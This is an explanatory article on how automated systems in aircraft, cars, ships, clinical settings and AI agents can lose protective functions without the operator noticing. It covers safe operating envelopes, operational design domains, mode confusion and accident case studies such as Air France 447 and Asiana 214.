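# Silent Degradation in Automated Systems: How the Safe Operating Envelope Can Shrink Without the Operator Being Told

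## The safe operating envelope and how to write it down

Silent degradation occurs when an automated system loses part of its ability to work safely and the person in charge does not find out in time to act. An autopilot may drop one of its protections in flight, a car's camera may lose range in fog, or a hospital may apply a risk model to patients unlike those the developers tested it on. In each case the system keeps running and appears normal, and its outputs often still look reasonable. Aviation has the best-documented cases, but drivers, clinicians and software engineers face the same problem.

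A system's *safe operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which someone has shown that the system, in its present state, works safely. The word "envelope" comes from the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly. A *protective function* is a part of the system that prevents, limits or warns of a dangerous state, such as a stall warning, automatic emergency braking or a check that blocks a drug order above the maximum dose. Losing a protective function shrinks the envelope even if the system performs its main task as before, because some conditions were safe only because of that protection.

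The *operator* is the person, such as a pilot, driver, clinician, engineer or user, who is supposed to supervise the system and act when it cannot. A driver who is reading a phone instead of supervising is still the operator. The International Organization for Standardization's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* likewise defines levels of automation by the role the human is meant to play, regardless of what the human actually does.

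A *mode* is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. For example, pulling back on the stick of an Airbus airliner has different effects under different flight control laws. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. An *annunciation* is any signal to the operator of the system's state or a change in that state, such as a lamp, a chime, a message or a vibration in the seat. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers built and tested it on, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and feeds its images to a model trained on images from the old one.

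### How the envelope shrinks when nothing has failed

Engineers usually set a system's limits once, during design, assuming clean sensors and a known software version. But the safe operating envelope at any moment depends on the current condition of the sensors, the software version and the surroundings. All of these can change while every part works as intended.

Stopping distance gives a simple example. Suppose a car's automation needs a time t between detecting an obstacle and starting to brake, and then brakes at a constant deceleration a. At speed v the car travels vt before the brakes act and v²/2a afterwards, so the distance it needs is

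d = vt + v²/2a

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 15 m plus about 64 m, or about 79 m in all. It can therefore drive safely at 30 m/s only if it can detect a stationary obstacle at least 79 m ahead. Now suppose that fog cuts the detection range to 50 m. Solving the same equation for speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

which comes to about 23 m/s (83 km/h). If the car stays at 30 m/s and an obstacle appears at 50 m, the car hits it at about 20 m/s. No component reports a fault, and none has one. The camera is delivering an accurate picture of fog.

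The same formula shows what other changes do. The figures below are illustrative.

| Present state | Detection range | Delay | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry road | 79 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 30 m/s |
| Software update doubles the delay | 79 m | 1.0 s | 7 m/s² | 27 m/s |
| Wet road | 79 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 23 m/s |
| Fog | 50 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 23 m/s |
| Fog and wet road | 50 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 18 m/s |

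A car travelling at 23 m/s can stop in time in fog alone or on a wet road alone, but the last row shows that it cannot when both are present. A specification with only separate speed limits for fog and rain would still allow 23 m/s in that case.

Regulators already use this kind of arithmetic. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. It sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, assuming braking at 5 m/s². For example, the minimum is 110 m for 110 km/h and 50 m for 70 km/h. With that gentler braking and the same half-second delay, the formula above gives 72 km/h for a 50 m range, close to the regulation's 70 km/h.

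The regulation also distinguishes two speeds. The "specified maximum speed" is the one the manufacturer declares for optimum conditions. The "maximum operational speed" is the one the system selects for current sensor and environmental conditions, so it changes as the envelope shrinks and grows. Manufacturers must have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that reduce the detection range. They must also give evidence that wear and ageing will not take the range below the minimum over the system's lifetime.

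The car industry has a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers systems that behave dangerously without any electrical or electronic malfunction, while an older series, ISO 26262, covers the malfunctions. ISO 21448 divides the causes into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. In the fog example, omitting visibility from the specification would be an insufficiency of specification, and using a camera with too short a range for the car's speed would be an insufficiency of performance. A particular condition, such as the fog, then triggers the hazard. ISO notes that these problems are especially relevant to machine learning, and its examples include causes as ordinary as the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera.

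ISO accepts that a camera too weak for its job could be considered a design fault, but it keeps the two standards separate because the ISO 26262 series covers departures from an intended function that is presumed safe. A self-diagnosis that catches every fault covered by ISO 26262 could therefore still give no warning in fog, since the car is doing what its designers intended.

Software that learns from data makes the safe operating envelope harder to write down. The preprint *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes such a system as a combination of code, data, feature definitions (the rules that turn raw data into model inputs), trained model, prompt and execution environment. The system's behaviour depends on all of these parts, so a change to the prompt or the data can move the envelope while the code stays the same. The envelope can also move when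 none of the parts change. A model that met its requirements in January may fail them in June because the world that supplies its inputs has changed.

### Four ways a loss can stay silent

A shrinking envelope does no harm by itself if the operator learns of it and has time to respond. This can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

In the simplest case, no signal exists because nobody built a detector for the condition. For example, the United Nations rules on driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible, acknowledge that such a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. The driver is expected to be in control at all times. In effect, the driver has to detect those conditions, so the arrangement works only as well as the driver keeps watch.

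A signal can also be broken. The lamp may have burned out, or the monitor may depend on the sensor it is supposed to check. A broken signal is dangerous because it usually suggests that all is well. For example, a warning lamp that cannot light looks the same as one with nothing to warn about. Designers have some choice over which mistake a broken signal causes. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a lane keeping system to show a dedicated signal while it is active, and to get positive confirmation from its self-check before it can activate. If the "active" lamp fails, the driver is likely to conclude that the system is off and take the wheel, which is the safer mistake. The regulation also requires an optical signal for failures, and if that lamp is dead, the driver may believe a failed system is working.

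An operator may also fail to notice or understand a signal that works. ISO 21448 treats user confusion, overload and inattentiveness as possible results of a badly designed interface, so they are the designer's problem as well as the user's. Its example of mode confusion is a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off. Driver attention was also a central issue in the US road safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Whoever writes the envelope therefore cannot take a logged signal as proof that the operator noticed or understood it.

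Finally, the signal may come too late. Two researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean give the clearest treatment of this, for ships that sail partly under automatic control. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, compare two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, runs from the alert to the moment when the operator can give the correct response. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time from the automation's detection of a possible problem to the moment when it must start a fallback, meaning a simpler safe action such as stopping. The operator can help only if

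T_MR < T_DL

The indicative response times are under 10 seconds for an operator who is already watching, under 120 seconds for one who is at the controls but busy, and under 10 minutes for one who may be asleep elsewhere on board. A ship at 10 knots covers about 600 metres in 120 seconds and about 3 kilometres in 10 minutes. Even an accurate, clear alarm is useless to a sleeping officer if it reaches them two minutes before the deadline.

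The right fix depends on which of these has happened, so it helps to establish that first. A louder chime won't help if no sensor detects the condition, and a better fog detector won't help if the driver never looks at the display. More than one can apply at once. Adding a detector where there was none also adds a component that can fail.

### Operating limits for aircraft and ships

Aviation has been writing envelopes down the longest. An aircraft's flight manual gives limits for speed, weight, balance, altitude and temperature. Airliner operators also keep a minimum equipment list, which says which items may be out of service at departure and what restrictions then apply. Part of the written envelope therefore depends on the aircraft's current condition, but the list does not cover every change in that condition. Ice on a wing raises the speed at which the aircraft stalls, so the stalling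 speed that test pilots measured on a clean wing no longer applies, even though all the equipment works.

Ships need a somewhat different scheme because responsibility may pass between the automation, the crew and a control centre on shore. Fjørtoft and Rødseth define the operational envelope as a set of pairs (s, e), where s is a state of the ship and e is an event that can occur in that state. Events include technical failures that the designers anticipate. For every pair, the designers must name a task that deals with the event and decide who carries it out.

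In their example, a ship is following a planned track. Three states describe how demanding the situation is, based on visibility and on how closely and how soon another vessel will pass. As visibility falls or another vessel approaches, the ship moves from one state to the next, and the operator will probably have less time. If the ship leaves the envelope, the fallback is a full stop.

For some pairs, nobody can tell beforehand whether the automation will cope, which is common when a system relies on artificial intelligence. Fjørtoft and Rødseth argue that designers should not leave such pairs in the envelope, because they make it impossible to calculate the operator's deadline. The designer can limit how long the automation may try before it alerts the operator, or can put the operator in charge from the start. This seems right, but every pair that moves to the operator adds to the supervision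 that automation was meant to reduce. Fjørtoft and Rødseth present the scheme as a method of analysis that is still in progress, and they report no trial results.

### The operational design domain for vehicles

For road vehicles, the usual term is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving automation system or feature is specifically designed to operate. It includes restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes this definition from SAE J3016, SAE International's classification of driving automation.

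The ODD records the conditions the system's makers designed it for, while the safe operating envelope covers the conditions in which someone has shown the system, as it is today, to be safe. A car with a dirty camera has the same ODD as when it left the factory, but a smaller envelope.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, sets out how to write an ODD. It groups conditions under three headings:

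- scenery, meaning everything fixed in place, such as road types, junctions, lane markings and signs;
- environmental conditions, such as weather, particles in the air, light and data connections;
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself.

Under the rules for filling in these headings, an author who names a broad condition also accepts everything beneath it. "Rainfall" therefore includes a cloudburst, so the entry for a system that can handle only light rain must limit rain to less than 2.5 mm per hour. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that the author doesn't exclude. Limits can depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Limits can also include time, such as a maximum of two minutes of heavy rain. The combination of fog and wet road needs conditional limits like these.

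ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where the vehicle will work, and the *current operational domain*, the conditions around the vehicle right now. A city that buys an automated bus service should compare the ODD with the target operational domain before the service starts, because any condition on the streets that the ODD doesn't cover will need another safeguard. The vehicle or its supervisor must compare current conditions with the ODD throughout the trip. Testing should cover how the vehicle behaves inside the ODD, as it crosses the boundary, and outside it, including whether the system refuses to switch on.

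This scheme does not fully cover silent degradation because its three headings mostly describe the world outside the vehicle. The vehicle's internal condition appears in an informative annex, which manufacturers need not follow. A complete ODD might therefore omit the software version and the state of the sensors, which an envelope should include.

The ODD now carries considerable legal weight. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" through a safety case, a structured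 argument with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The real-world evidence must cover the ODD, so the validation leaves out any condition that the ODD omits.

### The envelope of an AI model

An AI model needs the same kind of record with different headings. A reasonable minimum is the population its developers tested it on, the inputs it accepts, its exact version, the tools it can use and the length of task it can complete.

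For a clinical model, the population might be adult inpatients at two hospitals, which leaves children and outpatients outside the envelope until someone tests the model on them. Inputs include details that are easy to overlook, such as the units of a laboratory result or the make of a scanner. The version should cover everything that Alenezi counts as part of the system, including the prompt and any documents the model retrieves text from, so changing the prompt creates a new version even if the model stays the same.

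Tools and task length matter most for agents, models that carry out a series of actions by themselves. An agent that developers tested with permission to read files has a different envelope once it can also delete them. Errors also accumulate over longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the true figures may be better, but success on short tasks is still weak evidence of success on long ones.

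Alenezi also gives a way to state what "works" means for a system with variable outputs. The developer chooses a set of test cases, several measures of quality and a threshold for each measure. A configuration c is acceptable if

m_j(B(c), D) ≤ τ_j for every j

where B(c) is the system's behaviour, D is the set of test cases, m_j is a measure such as error rate and τ_j is its threshold. (For measures where higher is better, the inequality runs the other way.) The result is always an estimate from a sample. If a model passes 300 representative cases without a single failure, the developer can say with about 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 1%, and cannot say that the rate is zero. The word "representative" carries most of the weight in that statement. The result holds for inputs that resemble D, which is why a description of D belongs in the envelope.

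### Recording who will notice

A limit protects people only if someone or something can detect when the system has crossed it. University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems requires developers to demonstrate safe operation within the defined conditions, detection when those conditions no longer hold, and a safe state afterwards. Many written envelopes cover the conditions thoroughly but include little about detection. Similarly, ISO 34503 describes monitoring as essential for the vehicle's decision to hand over control or stop, but places the requirements for monitoring outside its scope.

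The remedy is to add a column stating, for each limit, which person or device will detect a crossing and what should happen next. The entries below are examples for a car, a clinical model and an agent.

| Limit | Who or what notices | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Car: detection range of 79 m at 30 m/s | Continuous self-check of range | System slows the car and shows the reason |
| Car: rain below 2.5 mm per hour | Rain sensor | System lowers the speed or requests a takeover |
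| Car: windscreen glass of the type tested | Nobody | None: needs a check after every replacement |
| Clinical model: adult inpatients | Age and ward check on each record | System withholds the score |
| Clinical model: same laboratory methods as in testing | Data team, in a monthly review | Team retests the model, after up to a month of silence |
| Agent: tasks of up to one hour | Timer | Agent stops and asks the user |

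The most useful entry in the table is "nobody", because it identifies a loss that no signal would reveal. The entry for the monthly review identifies a loss that would be noticed late. Entries that name the operator deserve particular suspicion. ISO wants the boundaries of an ODD to be both objective and understandable to the driver, and these aims can conflict. A rainfall limit of 2.5 mm per hour is objective, but a driver can't measure it by looking through the windscreen. If the driver is supposed to notice when the limit is reached, it has to refer to something the driver can see.

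The system's response to a change needs the same care. The University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes* notes that handing control back to an operator may be the safest response to some changes and unsafe for others. In the fog example, it would be better to slow down before handing over, because a sudden handover at 30 m/s would give the driver a car already going too fast for the visibility.

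### What a written envelope cannot cover

A written envelope covers only the conditions its authors thought of, however careful they were. ISO concedes that in practice no vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything the vehicle may meet where it is deployed. The rules of inclusion can make this worse. If naming a zone includes everything inside it, hazards that nobody considered are included too and appear to be approved. Treating anything unlisted as outside the envelope is more cautious, but it does not solve the problem, because a vehicle cannot check for a property that its designers never thought to measure.

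In response, ISO 21448 calls for evaluating unknown scenarios separately from known ones and for monitoring incidents in the field after release. These steps will find some of the missing conditions, but in many cases only after the system has encountered them.

Writing limits in terms of effects as well as causes also reduces the need for foresight. Fog, smoke, a dirty lens and the wrong windscreen all shorten the detection range. A list of causes will miss some of them, but a limit on the range itself covers them all. That range is hard to measure, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle has no direct evidence that there was anything to detect. Its self-check must infer the range from other evidence, such as how far away it can still detect lane markings or the vehicle ahead. On an empty road in fog, it may have very little of this evidence.

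## Finding mode changes that switch off protection

An automated system can lose a protective function instantly when it changes from a mode that has the function to one that lacks it, whereas fog shrinks a car's safe operating envelope gradually. An operator who commands the change at least knows that something is different. But many changes happen without a command, and the only sign may be a few letters on a display.

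### How automation changes mode by itself

The best early evidence comes from Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), which studied the flight management system. This computer flies an airliner along a route the pilots have entered. Some of its mode changes are routine. For example, when a climbing aircraft reaches the selected altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding altitude.

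Other mode changes keep the aircraft within limits. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can select a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system automatically stops holding that rate and switches to a mode that controls airspeed. This makes the aircraft safer, but its vertical speed may change sharply without any pilot input.

The same input can also have different effects in different states. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after entering a mode called open descent. In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by descending, and the altitude limits that the crew programmed no longer apply. One of the three ways to enter it is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is levelling off within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. According to Sarter and Woods,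 the pilot did this and, not expecting a mode change, did not look for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Finally, a system may fall back to a simpler mode when it can no longer rely on its sensors, as the control laws of Airbus airliners do.

### Which protections each Airbus control law keeps

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's side-stick sends electrical signals to computers, which use rules called control laws to calculate how to move the control surfaces. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, explains these laws in its report on the loss of Air France flight 447.

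In normal law the computers limit the aircraft's pitch, bank, speed and load factor (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight). They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

Alternate law has several versions. The computers use alternate 2B when they have rejected all three sources of air data.

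| Protective function | Normal law | Alternate law in general | Alternate 2B | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor limit | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Pitch and bank limits | Kept | Reduced or lost | Lost | Lost |
| High-speed protection | Kept | Sometimes kept in reduced form | Lost | Lost |
| Angle-of-attack protection | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Stall warning | Rarely needed | Available | Available | Available |

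The last two rows matter most for Air France 447. Once the aircraft leaves normal law, a stall warning replaces the automatic stall protection, and the pilot becomes responsible for preventing a stall.

This change depends on a comparison of three airspeed measurements, each from a separate probe. The flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value strays too far from the other two, the computers discard it and average the rest. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2 law. They also change if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which would suggest that several probes have blocked at once.

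This design is sensible because a protection that acted on a false speed could itself endanger the aircraft. But it means the pilots lose the protection just when they lose reliable speed readings.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the accident sequence began when ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

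The flight recorders show what followed. Times run from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

- **0 seconds.** The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The speed on the left-hand display drops from about 275 knots to 60, and the control law changes from normal to alternate. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice.
- **11 seconds.** The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and then mentions alternate law.
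- **31 seconds.** The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing.
- **46 seconds.** The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. The pilot flying applies full thrust and continues to raise the nose. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet.
- **About 1 minute 40 seconds.** The captain has just returned. The stall warning stops after 54 seconds of continuous sound. The angle of attack is above 40 degrees, and the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.
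- **4 minutes 23 seconds.** The recording ends. Everyone on board died.

The stall warning stopped because the system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and it cannot give a stall warning without a valid reading. The rule prevents false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to work, but this aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds fell below the threshold.

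As a result, the warning worked backwards. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the right response to a stall, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped. BEA considers that it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned, so the validity rule probably did not determine the outcome, but it did make the situation harder for him to understand.

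### What was silent about it

Air France 447 does not fit the idea of silent degradation well. When the flight control law changed, a central display showed "PROT LOST", for "protections lost", and one of the copilots read out the change.

There are several reasons to doubt that the crew understood the message that the flight control law had changed. The autopilot disconnection alarm was far more conspicuous than anything else at that moment, and BEA thinks both pilots probably missed the change of law at first. The message is also the same for every version of alternate law, although some versions keep protections that others lose. It did not state that the aircraft could now stall as a result. According to BEA, the pilot flying may have held the common belief that this aircraft could not stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

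The displays did not show why the control law had changed either. A check designed to detect blocked probes had triggered the change, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.

The crew also lost a cue from the controls. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull back harder and harder to hold altitude as the speed falls. In alternate law, the A330 can slow down until it stalls without the pilot moving the stick.

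A second mode change, in the flight director, received no attention. The flight director is a pair of crossbars that show the pilot where to point the nose. They disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable and later reappeared by themselves. Before the failure, they had been guiding the pilots to hold their altitude. Just before the long stall warning, they were guiding them to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Small text on the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. BEA thinks the crossbars probably influenced the pilot flying. He had good reason to trust them, because they disappear when the system classifies its data as invalid.

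A recorded voice said "stall" for most of a minute, so the crew hardly lacked a signal. But this crew was not unusual. BEA studied earlier flights in which airspeed readings had failed, and almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Training helps explain this, since the two copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

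So the crew was alerted to the loss of angle-of-attack protection but probably did not understand it. The loss of the stall warning fits the definition of silent degradation more strictly, because the crew had no indication that the warning had stopped for lack of valid data. Pilots would normally take the end of a stall warning to mean that the stall is over.

### Asiana 214

Asiana flight 214 lost a protection without any fault in the aircraft. The Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected, which was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which controls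 engine thrust, then changed to a mode called HOLD.

On the 777, the autothrottle can normally "wake up" and add thrust if the speed falls too low. In HOLD mode it does not control speed or wake up. The pilot flying believed it would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The display showed the word HOLD, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. Someone who did not know the system well could also take the word to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed.

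The speed fell far below the target, and the crew tried to abandon the landing too late. The aircraft hit a seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach and their poor monitoring of airspeed. It listed the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in manuals and training as contributing factors. This division seems reasonable. The crew would have caught the problem in any mode if they had watched the airspeed, but low-speed protection is meant to help a crew that has stopped watching it.

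### What pilots know about their modes

Sarter and Woods give reason to think that gaps in knowledge are common even among competent pilots, so these accidents may not reflect only the failings of a few crews.

They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking about specific occasions when the flight management system had surprised them. The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, and 38 about the way the system calculates and follows a vertical path. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised were perhaps more likely to do so, so the counts show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. Sarter then watched ten crews train for the same aircraft over fifteen simulator sessions. The crews soon learned the standard tasks, but many still had trouble with uncommanded mode changes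 near the end of their training.

In the third and most revealing study, twenty pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown that type of aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built problems into the flight and asked the pilots questions during it.

One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle pushes the throttles towards takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Thirteen of them did not understand what the autothrottle does during takeoff, and the other three knew but did not apply that knowledge. One of the four who answered correctly was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

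Other results were similar:

- Five of the 20 could name both of the main mode indications that should appear during the takeoff run.
- Five knew when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.
- Three knew all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might need to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven knew none.

Sarter and Woods also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols vanished from the display, and some pilots looking straight at it took several minutes to notice, although Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely. They conclude that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a problem. The stall warning on Air France 447 had the same weakness, because it went silent when its data were invalid.

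Experience helped with everyday tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering its target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped less with rare events, because routine flying gives pilots little chance to discover what they do not know. Several pilots said afterwards that they had been unaware of these gaps in their knowledge.

The participants were a small group of volunteers from one airline, flying a system that is now decades old, so the percentages should not be applied to today's pilots. The more lasting finding is that people can operate a system well every day while misunderstanding what it will do in an emergency.

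Woods and Sarter later gave a general account of the problem in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It is most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command while the operator has gaps in their understanding of it and gets weak feedback about what it is doing.

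Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. A pilot may learn that the altitude mode has disengaged only when the aircraft flies through the target altitude. By then, the crew may have lost much of the time they had to respond.

### How to search for dangerous mode changes

A designer can look for these problems before anyone flies or drives the system. The basic method is a table of modes and transitions. For each mode m, let P(m) be the set of protective functions that work in it, and D(m) everything the operator can see, hear or feel. A transition from mode m to mode m′ then loses the functions

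L = P(m) − P(m′)

that is, those in the first set but not in the second. Every transition for which L is not empty needs a closer look. The worst are those that the operator did not command and for which D(m) = D(m′), because nothing the operator perceives has changed.

In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) apply this kind of analysis to an ordinary cruise control. On a rainy night, Degani set it to 40 mph, then pressed the accelerator when the traffic sped up. After about ten miles at 60 mph, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took an exit and lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for a turn. When the speed fell to 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

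Andre and Degani divide the system into five states. The only automatic transition is the one that surprised Degani. They also found that the controls look the same whether the cruise control is switched on but not engaged, or engaged while the driver is overriding it. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly must therefore remember which buttons they pressed to know what will happen when they release the accelerator. Andre and Degani argue that a safe design should not depend on that memory.

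No protection was lost in that incident, but the same analysis works when protection is lost. For example, a hypothetical car has cruise control that also keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The cruise control has four modes: off, following, overridden (while the driver presses the accelerator) and speed only (when the radar cannot detect vehicles).

| From | To | Trigger | Braking for the vehicle ahead | Dashboard |
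|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Following | Driver presses "set" | Gained | Green icon lights |
| Following | Overridden | Driver presses the accelerator | Lost | No change |
| Overridden | Following | Driver releases the accelerator | Regained | No change |
| Following | Speed only | Dirt blocks the radar | Lost | No change |
| Speed only | Following | Radar clears | Regained | No change |
| Following or speed only | Off | Driver presses the brake | Absent | Icon goes out |

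The next step is to write down what the driver believes. Suppose that the driver has a simple model in which the car brakes for other vehicles whenever the icon is lit. The designer runs the two models side by side, recording the machine's mode and the driver's belief after each event:

1. At the start, the machine is off and the driver believes it is off.
2. The driver presses "set". The machine is following, and the driver believes it will brake.
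3. Dirt blocks the radar. The machine holds its speed and ignores the vehicle ahead, but the driver still believes it will brake.

Two events are enough to create a dangerous mismatch between the mode the driver assumes and the actual mode. Training would not solve this, because even a driver who knew all four modes could not tell "following" from "speed only" by looking at the dashboard. Either the display has to show the difference, or the machine has to switch itself off with a clear alarm. Training could help with the accelerator, because drivers can feel whether they are pressing it and only need to learn that pressing it suspends automatic braking.

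Real systems are too large to check by hand. Ten subsystems with four modes each have more than a million combinations. A model checker is a program that explores every state a modeled system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. In 2002, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed that a model checker could find where a machine's behavior differs from the operator's mental model of it. He tested this on a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. If the pilot adjusted the climb rate while the aircraft was starting to level off, the autopilot dropped its instruction to stop at the selected altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing. The model checker found the mismatch automatically.

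### What the method misses

The result depends on the operator model, which is the designer's guess about what operators believe. Beliefs vary between operators, and a search based on the training manual will miss the misunderstandings that pilots develop on the job. Studies like Sarter and Woods's can supply more realistic models. Even a correct model of what operators know is not enough, because they may not apply that knowledge, as happened with the three pilots who understood the autothrottle. The method also assumes that operators notice every change on the display, but they often miss such changes.

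The search, like a written envelope, covers only what someone has listed. A table of control laws would not include the A330's 60-knot rule, because that rule was a condition inside the stall warning rather than a named mode. The remedy is to list every condition that can disable a protective function, including rules about when data counts as valid, and to treat each one as a mode change. The table will still omit any function that the documents omit. The Boeing 737 MAX's pilot manuals, for example, did not mention the function that moved the plane's tail.

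A table also applies to only one software version, so each update needs a new comparison. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline used three slightly different versions of the flight management system, and pilots found that an entry one version accepted could fail in another.

Finally, the method assumes that a loss of protection involves a change of state that the designer can write down. A predictive model may become less accurate as its inputs change without any such transition. A sensor can also fail while the system stays in its normal mode. When frozen sensors defeated the stall protection of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in 2008, the state table would still have listed the aircraft as fully protected.

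## Finding faults that the automation hides

When a fault develops without a change of mode, automation can keep the displays looking normal in three ways. It may compensate for a growing problem until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. It may replace a lost input with a worse one and carry on. Or it may accept an input that is wrong but plausible.

### Compensation: China Airlines 006

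An autopilot is a control loop that compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and moves the controls to reduce the difference. The largest correction it can make is its *control authority*. While the necessary correction stays below that limit, the aircraft stays close to the desired state. An operator who watches only the aircraft's state therefore cannot tell a small disturbance from one that will soon need more correction than the autopilot can make.

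On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight from its data recorder. The automation had reduced power on all four engines in turbulence and was restoring it when the outer right engine failed to speed up with the others. About 90 seconds later that engine flamed out, meaning it stopped burning fuel.

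The uneven thrust pushed the nose to the right and made the aircraft roll the same way. Pilots normally correct this with left rudder, but the autopilot did not use the rudder. It could correct only by turning the control wheel to the left, by no more than about 23°.

| Time since the engine first lagged | Control wheel | Share of authority used | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 20 s | 7° left | 31% | 2° left |
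| 2 min 00 s | 20° left | 87% | 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left | 100% | 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | At the limit | 100% | Level |
| 3 min 23 s | At the limit | 100% | 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s | Captain disconnects the autopilot | None | 64° right |

Between the first two rows, the autopilot used more than half its authority, while the bank angle changed by about one degree. Once the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right, slowly at first.

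The captain knew that the engine had failed. He was watching the falling airspeed, and he disconnected the autopilot only so that he could lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft was nearly on its side. It rolled over and dived into cloud. All three attitude indicators, which show the aircraft's position relative to the horizon, had turned on their sides, and the pilots concluded that the instruments had failed. The NTSB found that the crew had most likely become disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud, and landed at San Francisco with parts of the tail missing. Two people were seriously injured.

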